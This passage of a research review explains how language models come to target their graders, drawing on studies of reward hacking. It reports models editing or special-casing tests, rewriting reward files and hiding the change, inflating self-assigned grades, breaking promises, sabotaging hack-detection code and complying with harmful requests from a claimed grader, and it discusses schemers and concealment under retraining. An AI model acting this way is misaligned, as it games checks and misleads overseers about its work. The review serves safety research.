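On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked more than before, and almost as often as a model trained entirely on hacks with the original instruction still in place. Hacking fell when the researchers kept that instruction in the training prompts for the honest solutions.

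The reasoning that came before the answers probably explains this. Half of it mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. Training strengthened this reasoning along with the honest code that followed. This fits Turner and Steven Byrnes's shared view that credit goes to whatever the agent was thinking when it succeeded.

The experiment used supervised training on selected answers, so no reward signal was involved. The researchers also didn't test examples containing only code, which would show whether the reasoning was responsible. The same training reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, but they still hacked more than after standard training. Azarbal and colleagues think the effect they found is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

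*Steering RL Training* found a weaker effect of the same kind in reinforcement learning. When the researchers used a perfect detector to discard every cheating answer, cheating still rose to 0.9%. Correct answers that also replaced the tests still earned reward and became more common.

### Pass/fail and graded scores

A coarse reward can be accurate and still carry little information. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of answering each hard question correctly, and GRPO compares eight answers per question. About 66% of these groups will contain no correct answer (0.95⁸), and the model will learn nothing from them under a pass/fail reward. A graded score, such as the share of tests a program passes, can still distinguish a nearly correct answer from a useless one.

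But a graded score can also guide an agent towards tampering. If pushing the parcel counter slightly adds 3 points and pushing it harder adds 10, training can reinforce slight pushes first and then harder ones. With a lamp that turns green at 500 points, small pushes usually won't turn it green, so the robot is less likely to discover that harder pushes would.

A coarse reward also limits what the robot can gain by tampering. A rigged counter might show 9,999 instead of 500, but a rigged lamp can only turn green. If the robot can reliably sort 500 parcels a day, rigging the lamp only saves it work. If it can sort only 300, rigging may be the only behavior that ever turns the lamp green, and therefore the only one that training strengthens. A pass mark is therefore safer when the robot can reach it without tampering.

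### Rewards that go missing

If a reward goes missing at random, the training program can skip that update. If 30% of a robot's rewards are missing, it learns from the remaining 70%, and the average direction of the updates doesn't change. But the average can change if the robot's actions affect which rewards go missing. Suppose the robot loses a point for dropping a parcel, but the camera doesn't cover the area behind a shelf, and the program records an unseen drop as zero. The robot then loses no points for dropping parcels behind the shelf, so it learns to drop them there.

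In monitored Markov decision processes, the agent's actions can affect whether it sees its reward. Parisi and colleagues point out that a few hidden rewards can make the problem hard, even if most rewards are visible and informative. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* studies agents that use a learned model to predict the rewards they can't see, so they don't need to observe the reward for every action in every state.

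*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* gives an algorithm for deciding when to observe rewards. The agent learns how the environment and the monitor behave. It plans some actions to see rewards it is still unsure about, and others to earn reward using what it already knows. If some rewards can never be seen, it aims for the best worst-case result. The algorithm learned faster than earlier methods on a range of benchmark tasks.

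### Paying to see the reward

In other designs, the agent incurs a penalty for observing its situation. *Markov decision processes with observation costs* (2022) describes an agent that decides at each step whether to observe. If it doesn't, it has to repeat its last action. It still receives any resulting reward, but doesn't find out how much.

Suppose the parcel robot has 100 parcels left and can give up some points to see its score once. Its old sorting method earns an average of 0.6 points per parcel. A new method earns either 1 point per parcel or nothing, and the robot thinks these are equally likely. If it doesn't look, its best choice is the old method, which earns 60 points on average.

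If the robot tries the new method on one parcel and then looks, it has a 50% chance of finding that the method works and earning 100 points. Otherwise it goes back to the old method for the other 99 parcels and earns 59.4. The average is 79.7, so the robot should be willing to trade up to 19.7 points for a single look.

This gives a robot that plans ahead a reason to care about the channel, even if its only goal is sorted parcels. It might protect the display from damage, or break the lock to look without giving anything up. Seeing the score doesn't raise it, but a robot that has learned how to get at the display may be closer to knowing how to change the counter behind it.

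The robot has a reason to read the counter only until it knows whether the new method works. Similarly, in Parisi and colleagues' corridor, the best policy never turns the monitor on. Each time the supervisor changes the counter's rule, the robot has a reason to look again. Letting the robot read the counter freely would remove this reason to break the lock, but a robot that already wanted points could use the readings to search for the switch that raises the count.

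## How language models come to target a grader they cannot see

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a large language model never reads its score, like a parcel robot with no display. But it can guess its score much better than the robot could, because it has read about unit tests, benchmarks and reinforcement learning before this stage of training. The tasks also contain clues, such as a folder of tests. The model may therefore have access to its reward by inference. That doesn't explain why it would use this access, since it could earn the same reward by getting good at the tasks.

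### Training selects on behavior

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) starts from the fact that reinforcement learning rewards what a model does, whatever its reasons. It describes a model as a collection of cognitive patterns, computations that influence the model's actions. For example, one pattern might make a robot grab any trash it sees. If grabbing trash earns reward, training gives that pattern more influence.

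A motivation is a more flexible kind of pattern that favors whichever actions the model predicts will bring about a particular result. For a reward-seeking motivation, that result is reward. If the model's predictions about the grader are accurate, these actions score well, and training strengthens the motivation that led to them.

In one of Mallen and Shlegeris's examples, a coding model's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that judges its answers. Suppose the coding model's goal is a high number in the log file where its developers record rewards. If the only way to raise that number is to pass tests, training strengthens this goal. If the model can edit the log, it can achieve the goal without earning any reward, so the goal weakens relative to others. The parcel robot had the same problem when it painted a high number on its display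 instead of rigging its counter.

Three families of motives would do best in this example:

| Family | Why it earns high reward in training | What it might do in use |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers, including reward-seekers | They want reward itself, or to have influence once the model is in use | Keep doing whatever seems to be scored |
| Schemers | They have a long-term goal and must earn reward to reach a position where they can pursue it | Try to gain power |
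| Kludges | They combine many narrow motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, that happen to add up to high reward | Depends on the motives, but may be much like its behavior in training |

All three would behave similarly during training. The table leaves out the motive developers usually want, which is to follow their instructions as they intended. If a test contains a mistake, a model that passes it anyway gets more reward than one that writes correct code, so training works against the intended motive whenever the grader is wrong.

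Developers may still get none of the three, because training usually stops well short of the highest possible reward. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that many models probably finish training without learning hacks that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them. What the model learned from human text still has a large influence, and it may give the intended motive an early advantage.

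A single goal that applies to every task may be simpler for a network to represent than hundreds of separate habits, which favors fitness-seekers and schemers. But habits are faster, because the model can act on them without first working out what the grader will reward. A schemer has to do even more reasoning, because it must also keep track of why it seeks reward. If it never has a reason to do anything except earn reward, it might lose the rest of its plan and become a reward-seeker.

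The best argument for expecting reward-seeking rather than a kludge of separate motives is that reward-seeking can handle unfamiliar tasks. A model that has only learned to score well with one reward model and one kind of test has no learned response to a new kind of grader, whereas a model that reasons about how it will be graded can often work out what to do. Each time this succeeds, training strengthens the general approach. But if developers use only a handful of graders, a kludge with one motive for each could be enough.

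### When thinking about the grader pays

A toy model makes this argument more precise. Suppose a language model reasons about how to get reward on a fraction p of its attempts at a task. Then

expected reward = p × S_reward + (1 − p) × S_local

S_reward is its average score when it reasons about reward. S_local is its average score on the other attempts, when it relies on skills it has learned for this kind of task. If p depends on a single parameter through the usual S-shaped curve, the push that training gives that parameter is proportional to

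p(1 − p)(S_reward − S_local)

Training makes reasoning about reward more common if that reasoning scores better than the alternative. The toy model assumes that a reward-seeker can do well, but only if it is capable enough and can infer what the grader rewards.

Whether training encourages a model to reason about its grader depends partly on how much the model can learn about that grader. For example, a coding model might reason about its grader on 1% of attempts and score 0.4 on the rest. When it does reason about the grader, it scores 0.7, because the names of the test files reveal a lot about the tests. Training's push toward this reasoning is 0.01 × 0.99 × (0.7 − 0.4), or about +0.003. If the developers then remove the file names and vary the tests, the model's score when it reasons about the grader falls to 0.35. The push becomes 0.01 × 0.99 × (0.35 − 0.4), or about −0.0005, so training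 makes the model less likely to reason about its grader.

The push reverses only because the score fell below 0.4. A drop to 0.5 would have weakened the push without reversing it. If the task were so hard that the model's local skill was only 0.2, a score of 0.35 would still give a positive advantage. Hiding the grader should therefore work best on tasks the model can already do fairly well without thinking about how it will be graded.

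An advantage at the start isn't always enough for reward-seeking to win, because the model's local skill improves too, and the model practices it on 99% of attempts. Suppose the model learns everything at the same rate and its score when reasoning about reward stays at 0.7. If it trains in just one environment (a set of tasks with its own grader), its local skill will catch up when the share of attempts on which it thinks about reward has risen from 1% to only about 1.01%.

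Training in many environments can change the outcome, because the habit of asking what the grader will reward could be useful in all of them, while skill at sorting lists may not help with writing web pages. If the habit transfers perfectly and the local skills don't transfer at all, every environment strengthens the same habit, but each local skill must improve separately. With the numbers above, it then takes at least about 140 environments for reward-seeking to reach half of all attempts before the local skills catch up. If the model initially thinks about reward on only 0.1% of attempts, it takes about 1,300.

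This threshold, called the critical diversity, also depends on learnability, or how quickly a skill improves with practice. In simulations where the environments differ and skills transfer only partly, reward-seeking still becomes more common as the number of environments grows, provided it has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills.

Transfer could also undo the benefit of hiding the grader. Working out what a hidden grader rewards is a skill, and a model that practises it in a thousand environments might raise its score from 0.35 to well above 0.4. The developers would need to limit what the model can learn about its graders throughout training, as well as what it can see in any one task.

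The toy model is very simplified. It assumes that an attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, and that getting better at the task doesn't help on attempts that do. Getting better probably does help on those attempts, because a language model that knows what a test checks still has to write the code. The toy model is mainly useful for identifying what researchers would have to measure.

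### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A reward-seeker can behave just like a model that cares about its developers, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed about their graders. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on these beliefs. This definition leaves open whether the model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

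The simplest way to change a model's beliefs about what the grader prefers would be to tell it in the prompt, but capable models often suspect they are being tested. In one case, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward it for doing so. A model that says it prefers users to graders may therefore just be trying to please a grader.

Højmark and colleagues instead used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on made-up documents until it treats their claims as facts. They wrote descriptions of fictional worlds and had a language model turn each one into about 4,600 articles, memos, training manuals and similar documents. The documents described what people wanted or graders rewarded but never showed an AI acting on it, so the trained model couldn't simply copy the behavior.

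Most of the claims were about harmless programming style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or a compact expression called a comprehension. In one world, OpenAI's grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred loops, and in the other these preferences were reversed. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each world and compared the copies' code.

An earlier attempt described only one party's preference at a time, which didn't work. A model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and began to use them. A model that had learned only that graders liked comprehensions might assume that users liked them too. Giving the two parties opposite preferences rules out the explanation that the model inferred one party's preference from the other's.

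If R is how often a copy uses comprehensions, the measure is

Δ = logit R(grader prefers them, user does not) − logit R(user prefers them, grader does not)

The logit, the logarithm of the odds, lets researchers compare habits that start out common with habits that start out rare. A positive Δ means the model's behavior favors the grader. The researchers repeated the comparison with OpenAI's leadership in place of users, and with EU law as a control that they expected to matter least to models.

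### Checking the measure on known targets

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models whose motives they already knew. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please graders, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right target for all three. For example, the version trained to please graders used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader liked them and users didn't than when those preferences were reversed.

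The method did less well with the version trained to please users. On three other sets of tasks, this version sided slightly with the grader against the user, although it had moved towards the user compared with the original gpt-oss-120b. The researchers think the training was probably at fault, since the original already leaned towards the grader and this version had learned its new motive least thoroughly. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means the measure is more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for identifying which party a single model cares about most.

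### Promises at two stages of training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, copies that OpenAI had saved at different points while training its reasoning model o3. They came from a run meant only to improve the model's capabilities, with no safety training, so they differ from the o3 that OpenAI released.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. If later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents, we'd expect a growing effect in those conflicts too. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks but weaker and less consistent on some of the longer ones.

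The researchers then replaced programming style with honesty. In one test, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, and the model has to choose between keeping its promise and completing its coding task. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the reverse. This is how often they broke the promise:

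| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds that the model would break a promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. The same pattern appeared in a test that tempted the model to falsify records.

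Before reading any of the documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise about as often as the copy that believed the grader rewarded finished tasks, so the documents don't seem to have made it more dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behavior. This is encouraging because a belief alone could make the model honest most of the time, but its honesty would then depend on what it thought the grader rewarded. In one transcript, the model recalled that the leadership regarded broken promises as a serious failure, decided that its answers were usually graded on passing tests, and broke the promise.

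In this experiment, the models never saw a reward, and what they learned about the grader was false. So a model can pursue a mistaken idea of its reward, as the parcel robot could.

### A model trained to hack

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave Højmark and colleagues two models it had trained on coding problems with unit tests. Both had learned to tamper with their reward by changing the test files. They might have learned only that method, or they might have learned to target graders in general.

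The results suggest that the effect was more general, at least for one of the models. The documents covered only programming style and never mentioned changing tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that tampered. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had also noticed that gpt-oss-120b reasoned about reward more openly than Kimi did.

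Kimi might have changed less partly because the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which were less relevant to Kimi because it is not an OpenAI model.

### How far the measurements go

Højmark and colleagues caution that their evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming tasks. They add that the models used to check the method may have learned shallow habits, and that a model that becomes a reward-seeker over a long training run might be quite different.

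The documents about graders could also have been more convincing than those about users, which would make models seem to care more about graders than they do. That wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew from one checkpoint to the next, since every checkpoint was trained on the same documents. Training on the documents might have changed the models in other ways, and the researchers didn't test broadly for such changes. Models also sometimes failed to recall the new facts during complicated tasks.

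The method took a lot of trial and error to get right. If it found no reward-seeking in a new model, it would be hard to know whether the model was safe or the documents had failed to change its beliefs. More capable models might also realise that somebody had changed their beliefs and hide how they would otherwise behave.

The experiments show that models act on what they infer about the grader, and that this can become more common as training goes on. They changed what models believed about the grader, but not how easily models could find out about it during the original training, so they don't show whether o3 would have become less of a reward-seeker if OpenAI had given it fewer clues.

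### What models leave unsaid

Without changing a model's beliefs, researchers can also look for signs that it is thinking about its grader. Reasoning models sometimes mention graders in the chain of thought they write before answering. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so a model's chain of thought is an incomplete guide to its actions.

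Anthropic has looked for similar signs in its Claude models. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 openly speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. For example, it might guess what a hidden test would catch and choose its answer accordingly. Researchers also examined the model's internal activity in a sample of episodes and found signs of unspoken awareness of a grader in about 5% of them. In about 0.5%, the model seemed to be considering how to exploit the grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model, concludes that the effects on behavior seemed modest but that the trend is worth watching.

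Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of a single model, describes a more detailed investigation. The investigation used another version of the model, so the results may not apply exactly to the released model. The researchers divided coding environments into two groups by how likely it was that a model could exploit the AI grader that scored its work.

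Researchers read the model's internal activity with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns the activity into short descriptions in words. They took 50 random points from each transcript and had Claude judge whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader. Most of this awareness was passive, meaning the model only represented that somebody would grade its work. In some cases, the model seemed to be choosing its actions to suit the grader, though this almost never appeared in its text.

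Awareness was more common in environments whose graders were easier to exploit, and nearly all apparent exploitation occurred there. Awareness also rose during training, mainly in those environments, although the passive kind rose more. A separate monitor read only the chain of thought, looking for references to guidelines or instructions that didn't exist in the task, and flagged far fewer episodes. Those episodes suggest that a model with no description of its grader sometimes makes one up.

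The autoencoder can produce false output too, so Anthropic checked its results with a simpler method, which measured how closely the model's activity resembled its activity on sentences about being graded. The two methods broadly agreed. A third tool, the sparse autoencoder, did not detect any grader awareness.

### Suppressing the thought of a grader

Finding these representations doesn't show that they affect what the model does, so Anthropic tried suppressing them. The researchers recorded the model's activity on "The Assistant is writing code:" and on similar phrases that also said the Assistant was in training and a grader would score the code. The difference between the two sets of recordings gave them a direction in the model's activity that represents being graded. While the model worked, they pushed its activity away from that direction, weakly enough to keep its writing coherent.

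In its messages to users, the model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, draw attention to its own good conduct or announce that it was following instructions. The researchers believed graders were encouraging these habits. The code itself changed much less.

The model also earned less reward for its behavior. The drop was largest when the researchers suppressed the direction most specific to using a style to exploit an AI judge. In terms of the toy model, this suggests that thinking about the grader had been raising the model's score in these environments, so further training would probably strengthen that thinking. The test is rough, because suppressing a representation may affect other things the model needs for the task.

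The model showed little awareness of a grader in transcripts of Anthropic's staff using it for real work. When the researchers rewrote training tasks to look more like this work, the three habits became less common and reward fell. But grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else about the training tasks must also have encouraged the habits.

Anthropic found no serious increase in misbehavior when it suppressed grader awareness, and doesn't regard these results as a cause for concern about the model's alignment. The effects it measured were mostly on presentation. It didn't test whether strengthening the representation would make the model cheat more.

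### What a vaguer grader would select for

If models get more reward by inferring the grader's criteria and reasoning about them, developers might try to make those criteria harder to infer. They could remove the names of tests, use several graders or make training tasks look like ordinary use. The worked example shows how this might reverse the pressure towards reward-seeking. However, the model might learn to pursue something close to reward that it can still infer.

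Mallen describes several such targets in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*. A model might want a high reward for the whole task, or it might care only about the return that follows its current action. Language models usually receive a single score at the end of a task, so these two goals lead to the same behavior and training doesn't favor either one. A model might also want influence once it is in use, even if it has to give up some reward to get it. Or it might want its work to look good to its developers.

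A model can pursue some of these goals while knowing very little about its grader. Suppose hiding the tests lowers the coding model's score to 0.35 when it reasons about them, but it scores 0.5 when it asks itself what would impress a reviewer. It has read many code reviews, so it doesn't need clues from the task. Its local skill is 0.4, so training now discourages thinking about tests but encourages thinking about reviewers. To reduce both, the developers would have to improve the grader, not just hide it, so that impressive-looking work scores no better than ordinary work.

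A model that targets a grader could still behave better if it is unsure how the grader works. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen expects that such a model would typically guess how somebody might check its work and try to do well across the possibilities. If it knows the three inputs a test uses, it can write code that handles only those three, but if the test could use any input, the safest approach is to write code that works. It would still neglect anything it thought nobody could check, which may include much of what makes AI safety research good.

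It also matters whether the model is uncertain about what the grader wants or about whether there is a grader at all. Suppose a model thinks there is a 5% chance that it is in training. One kind of reward-seeker would act as if it were certainly being graded, because it can earn reward only if it is. Another kind would give its desire for reward less weight and act more on its other motives. Redwood Research notes that training may favor the first kind, because it never slacks off when it is in fact being graded. Making this kind of model less sure that it is being graded would change its behavior very little.

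### The risk of selecting for concealment

Vagueness could also make reward-seeking harder to detect. Developers could truthfully offer a model control of its own training in a sealed environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum, which Redwood Research calls an honest test. A model that wants only immediate reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then retrain it, while one that wants influence in later use should refuse to avoid revealing its aim.

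The test works only if the model believes the offer. A model that has spent its training guessing at hidden graders may reasonably suspect another one. If developers keep retraining models that fail the test, they may end up with models that distrust it or that care more about staying in use. Mallen worries that each round of retraining replaces an easily noticed motive with one that is harder to notice.

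Ordinary tests of behavior have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that it is the company's most aligned model to date on an automated audit. We'd hope for this result from a model with good motives, but Højmark and colleagues argue that a capable reward-seeker could also do well on such tests by working out what they reward, so a good score can't show which kind of model it is.

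Redwood Research suggests that developers reserve part of the prompt for accurate information about what they will reward, and never lie in it. If a reward-seeking model learned to trust this information, developers could change the model's target by changing what they write there, with little or no further training. The model would also have less reason to guess what they will reward.

In another method, inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that it may exploit the grader. A model that exploits the grader is then following instructions, so training no longer favors disobedience. Developers remove the instruction when they deploy the model, hoping that the model will then stop exploiting graders.

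Both methods give the model more information about its grader, which creates a risk that hiding the grader does not. If a model seeks reward and can tell exactly what its developers can measure, it can also tell what they can't, and it might do excellent work wherever they have promised to check and very little anywhere else.

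## What models do when shown their score, their tests or the grading rule

Researchers can test how models use knowledge of their graders by keeping the task the same and changing what the models can see or control. In the experiments so far, models have written their own grades, read the tests for their code, seen a score after each attempt, and read how they would be graded.

### Models that grade themselves

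A model that grades itself and receives that grade as its reward knows the reward exactly and controls it. Africa and Ting prove that such an agent does best by manipulating its reward if three conditions hold: some action, such as awarding itself full marks, always earns the maximum reward of 1; the agent can take this action in any situation; and honest work earns at most r_task on average, where r_task is less than 1.

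An agent that awards itself full marks at every step collects 1/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is the discount factor. If it works honestly for one step and then does as well as possible, it collects at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

1/(1 − γ) − (r_task + γ/(1 − γ)) = 1 − r_task

If honest summaries receive a reward of at most 0.8, each one gives the agent at least 0.2 less than manipulation would, however much the agent cares about later rewards. The proof depends heavily on its conditions. For example, manipulation must succeed every time, so the proof no longer applies if an inspector sometimes ignores the grade and checks the work.

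In the experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. When Llama's reward was its true score and it didn't grade itself, its summaries scored about 0.20. When its reward was its own grade, it gave its summaries about 0.95, but their true score was about 0.05. On film reviews, the self-assigned grades were only about 0.20 too high.

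Africa and Ting suspect that ambiguous tasks make full marks more tempting. A simpler explanation may be that models with low true scores have more room to inflate their grades. A model with a true score of 0.05 can inflate its grade by up to 0.95, but a model that is right 80% of the time can inflate it by at most 0.2. The summaries' true score also depended on how many words they shared with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words could score badly.

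Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that a capable model can do the task and manipulate its grade at the same time. But Mistral's reward no longer depended on its answers, so the 75% may only reflect an ability it already had.

When the grade had no effect on the reward, models graded their own reviews and arithmetic roughly accurately or even too low, though they still overrated their summaries. The experiment is therefore evidence about what models do when they can control their reward, rather than when they can only see it. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether its developers deploy it.

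### Tests that contradict the instructions

Few developers use the grade a model gives itself as its only reward. More commonly, a coding model can read the tests its work must pass, and sometimes edit them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models exploit this access.

Researchers took tasks from two programming benchmarks and changed the tests so that no correct program could pass. For example, if a function should return 4, a test might require 5, or both 4 and 5. They told models to follow the written description, leave the tests alone and stop if a test contradicted the description. A model could pass only by breaking these instructions, so its pass rate measures how often it cheated.

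When one test had the wrong value, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench but only 2.9% of the shorter problems from LiveCodeBench. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a particular test, created an object that counted as equal to anything, or counted a function's calls so that the function could give a different answer the second time.

The researchers then restricted access to the tests in SWE-bench. Read-only access preserved performance on the original tasks and stopped models from editing the tests, which was how Claude Opus 4.1 mostly cheated. Models could still cheat in other ways. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but made models worse at the original tasks, probably because tests help clarify a vague bug report.

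Hiding the tests removes the opportunity to cheat, but a model might still cheat if it could. It can't write a special case for a wrong answer it has never seen, so it would usually fail even if it tried hard to pass. In most of the few cases where a model did pass, it seems to have written more general code to cope with unexpected tests.

Other changes made a large difference while the tests stayed visible and editable. These are the cheating rates on tasks with contradictory tests:

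| Change | Benchmark | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several attempts, with feedback | SWE-bench | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

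The loosest instructions told models to pass all the tests, so some of that cheating arguably followed the instructions. But GPT-5 and o3 also cheated on more than 85% of LiveCodeBench tasks when told only to implement the description and not to modify the tests. Giving models the option to stop helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

Feedback on failed attempts also raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%. Whether that gain justifies the extra cheating depends on how often tests are wrong. If 5 tasks in 100 had contradictory tests, feedback would lead to about 2.9 more passes on the other 95 and 0.25 more instances of cheating on those 5. This estimate slightly overstates the benefit of feedback, because models sometimes cheated on the original tasks too.

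Models can learn to cheat when they are trained on tasks with exploitable tests. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model, on coding tasks of this kind. Its cheating rate on the altered LiveCodeBench problems rose from 3% to 38%, even with the strictest instructions. The researchers had taught some versions of the model to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations, but these versions also learned to cheat.

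### A score after every attempt

A model can learn from its score alone, even though a score, unlike a visible test, doesn't show what will pass. In 2025, Kefan Song and colleagues had language models repeatedly attempt puzzles, writing tasks and science problems, with all their earlier answers and scores in the prompt. The answers improved as this record grew, although the models' weights stayed the same. Wang and colleagues' recurrent network used its rewards in much the same way when playing slot machines, but they had trained it on exactly that kind of task.

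A model can raise its score while making its output worse in other ways. In a 2024 experiment by Alexander Pan and colleagues, a language model repeatedly rewrote social media posts to get more engagement. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) is the best-known early evidence that gaming can escalate. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. In an early task it could earn reward by agreeing with the user's politics, and in a later one by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then gave it a mock copy of its own training code, including the file that computed its reward, and a task that didn't require changing that file.

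In 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, the model rewrote the file to raise its reward. In seven of those, it also changed the tests to hide it. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. Both models could read the reward file, so the difference came from their training. Training the model not to game the early tasks made it tamper less often but didn't stop it.

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, four OpenAI models, including gpt-4o and o1-preview, gamed tasks without any such training, after repeatedly attempting them and reflecting on the results in the same conversation. Training gpt-4o-mini on highly rated answers from this process may also have made it more likely to game tasks.

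These experiments don't isolate the effect of seeing a score, because a model that makes more attempts has more chances to stumble on a way to cheat. If it cheats on 5% of attempts whether or not it sees a score, it will cheat at least once in about 40% of conversations with ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The feedback result in *ImpossibleBench* has the same weakness. A fair test would give two groups of models the same number of attempts and show the score to only one group.

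### A stated rule and a claimed grader

Users can also tell a model how they will grade its answer. School of Reward Hacks, by Mia Taylor and colleagues, is a set of 1,073 short tasks with grading rules that are easy to exploit. In one task, a user asks for a guide to smartphone battery problems and promises a higher rating for more solutions. In a response shown by Khursheed and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b claimed to list 66 separate fixes, though at least one appeared twice, and added a section on why the guide would score well. The versions that had learned the constitution gamed these tasks less often. Every task includes its grading rule, so we can't tell from these results how much the models would have gamed the tasks without it.

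In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues had a user claim to be John, one of the people who scored the model's answers in training. The user said that he gave low marks to hedging and partial answers, and asked the model to keep the conversation secret. He then made one of 313 harmful requests.

At first the model gave no harmful answers, with or without the claim. This is a little surprising, because the larger gpt-oss-120b already tended to side with graders when Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned it to hold beliefs about them.

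The researchers then trained the model for 150 steps, rewarding it for answering harmful requests that came with John's introduction and penalising it for answering those that didn't. By the end, it gave harmful answers to 96% of the test requests with the introduction and under 1% of those without it. Partway through training, it had answered up to a third of the requests without the introduction. The model's reasoning included the grader's preference as a reason to comply before 94% of its harmful answers, and mentioned that the conversation might be a test before 22% of them.

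The same training can teach a model to give harmful answers in response to cues other than its grader, so this behaviour doesn't necessarily show that the model will do anything for its grader. When Khursheed and colleagues rewarded harmful answers to requests written as maths problems, the share of these requests that the model answered harmfully rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps.

The model responded to a paraphrase of the user's introduction that had none of the original trigger words, so it had learned some of the meaning. But it also responded, less often, when the user said he was *not* a grader, which a model carefully pursuing a grader's approval would have no reason to do. Its reasoning about the grader may therefore be partly a justification it learned along with the behavior. The researchers ran this experiment only once, on one small model.

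### Permission to hack

Inoculation prompting, in which developers permit a hack during training and later withdraw the permission, can also target behavior other than hacking. Anthropic presents it as a way to limit bad habits that flawed training might teach, such as flattering users. In a toy example from *Inoculation Prompting*, every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompts include the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English once the instruction is removed.

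The most important test is a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They taught a model about several reward hacks and trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training where those hacks worked. When the model learned to hack, it also began to misbehave in other ways. It sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims, and it cooperated with malicious users. When asked to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Telling the model in one line of the training prompt that hacking was acceptable reduced this wider misbehavior by 75–90%, although the model still hacked more than 99% of the time in training.

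Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and the prompt described some ways to cheat. They scored its wider misbehavior from 0 to 1 by averaging ten measures, including whether it would use blackmail to avoid being monitored or frame a colleague for misconduct. The runs that learned to hack without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The runs that learned to hack with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

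### Why permission might work

The original explanation was that a model given permission to hack is following instructions when it does so. In an online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, someone who had worked on the project came to doubt this. In their view, the instruction makes the model behave even worse than the training examples, so training creates no pressure to strengthen a "reward hacking persona".

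A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose one parameter sets the probability p that a model hacks, through an S-shaped curve. Training on an example of a hack changes that parameter in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.95 if the model would hack 5% of the time. If the instruction alone raises p to 95%, 1 − p is only 0.05, so training changes the model much less. Kamin's rats learned little about the light for a similar reason.

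A third possibility is that the model still learns to hack but does so only when it sees the instruction. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers added one sentence to the training prompts, telling two small Qwen models that the test would pass perfectly if they did "this" without errors. The models exploited the loophole on nearly every training task, but almost never after the researchers removed the sentence.

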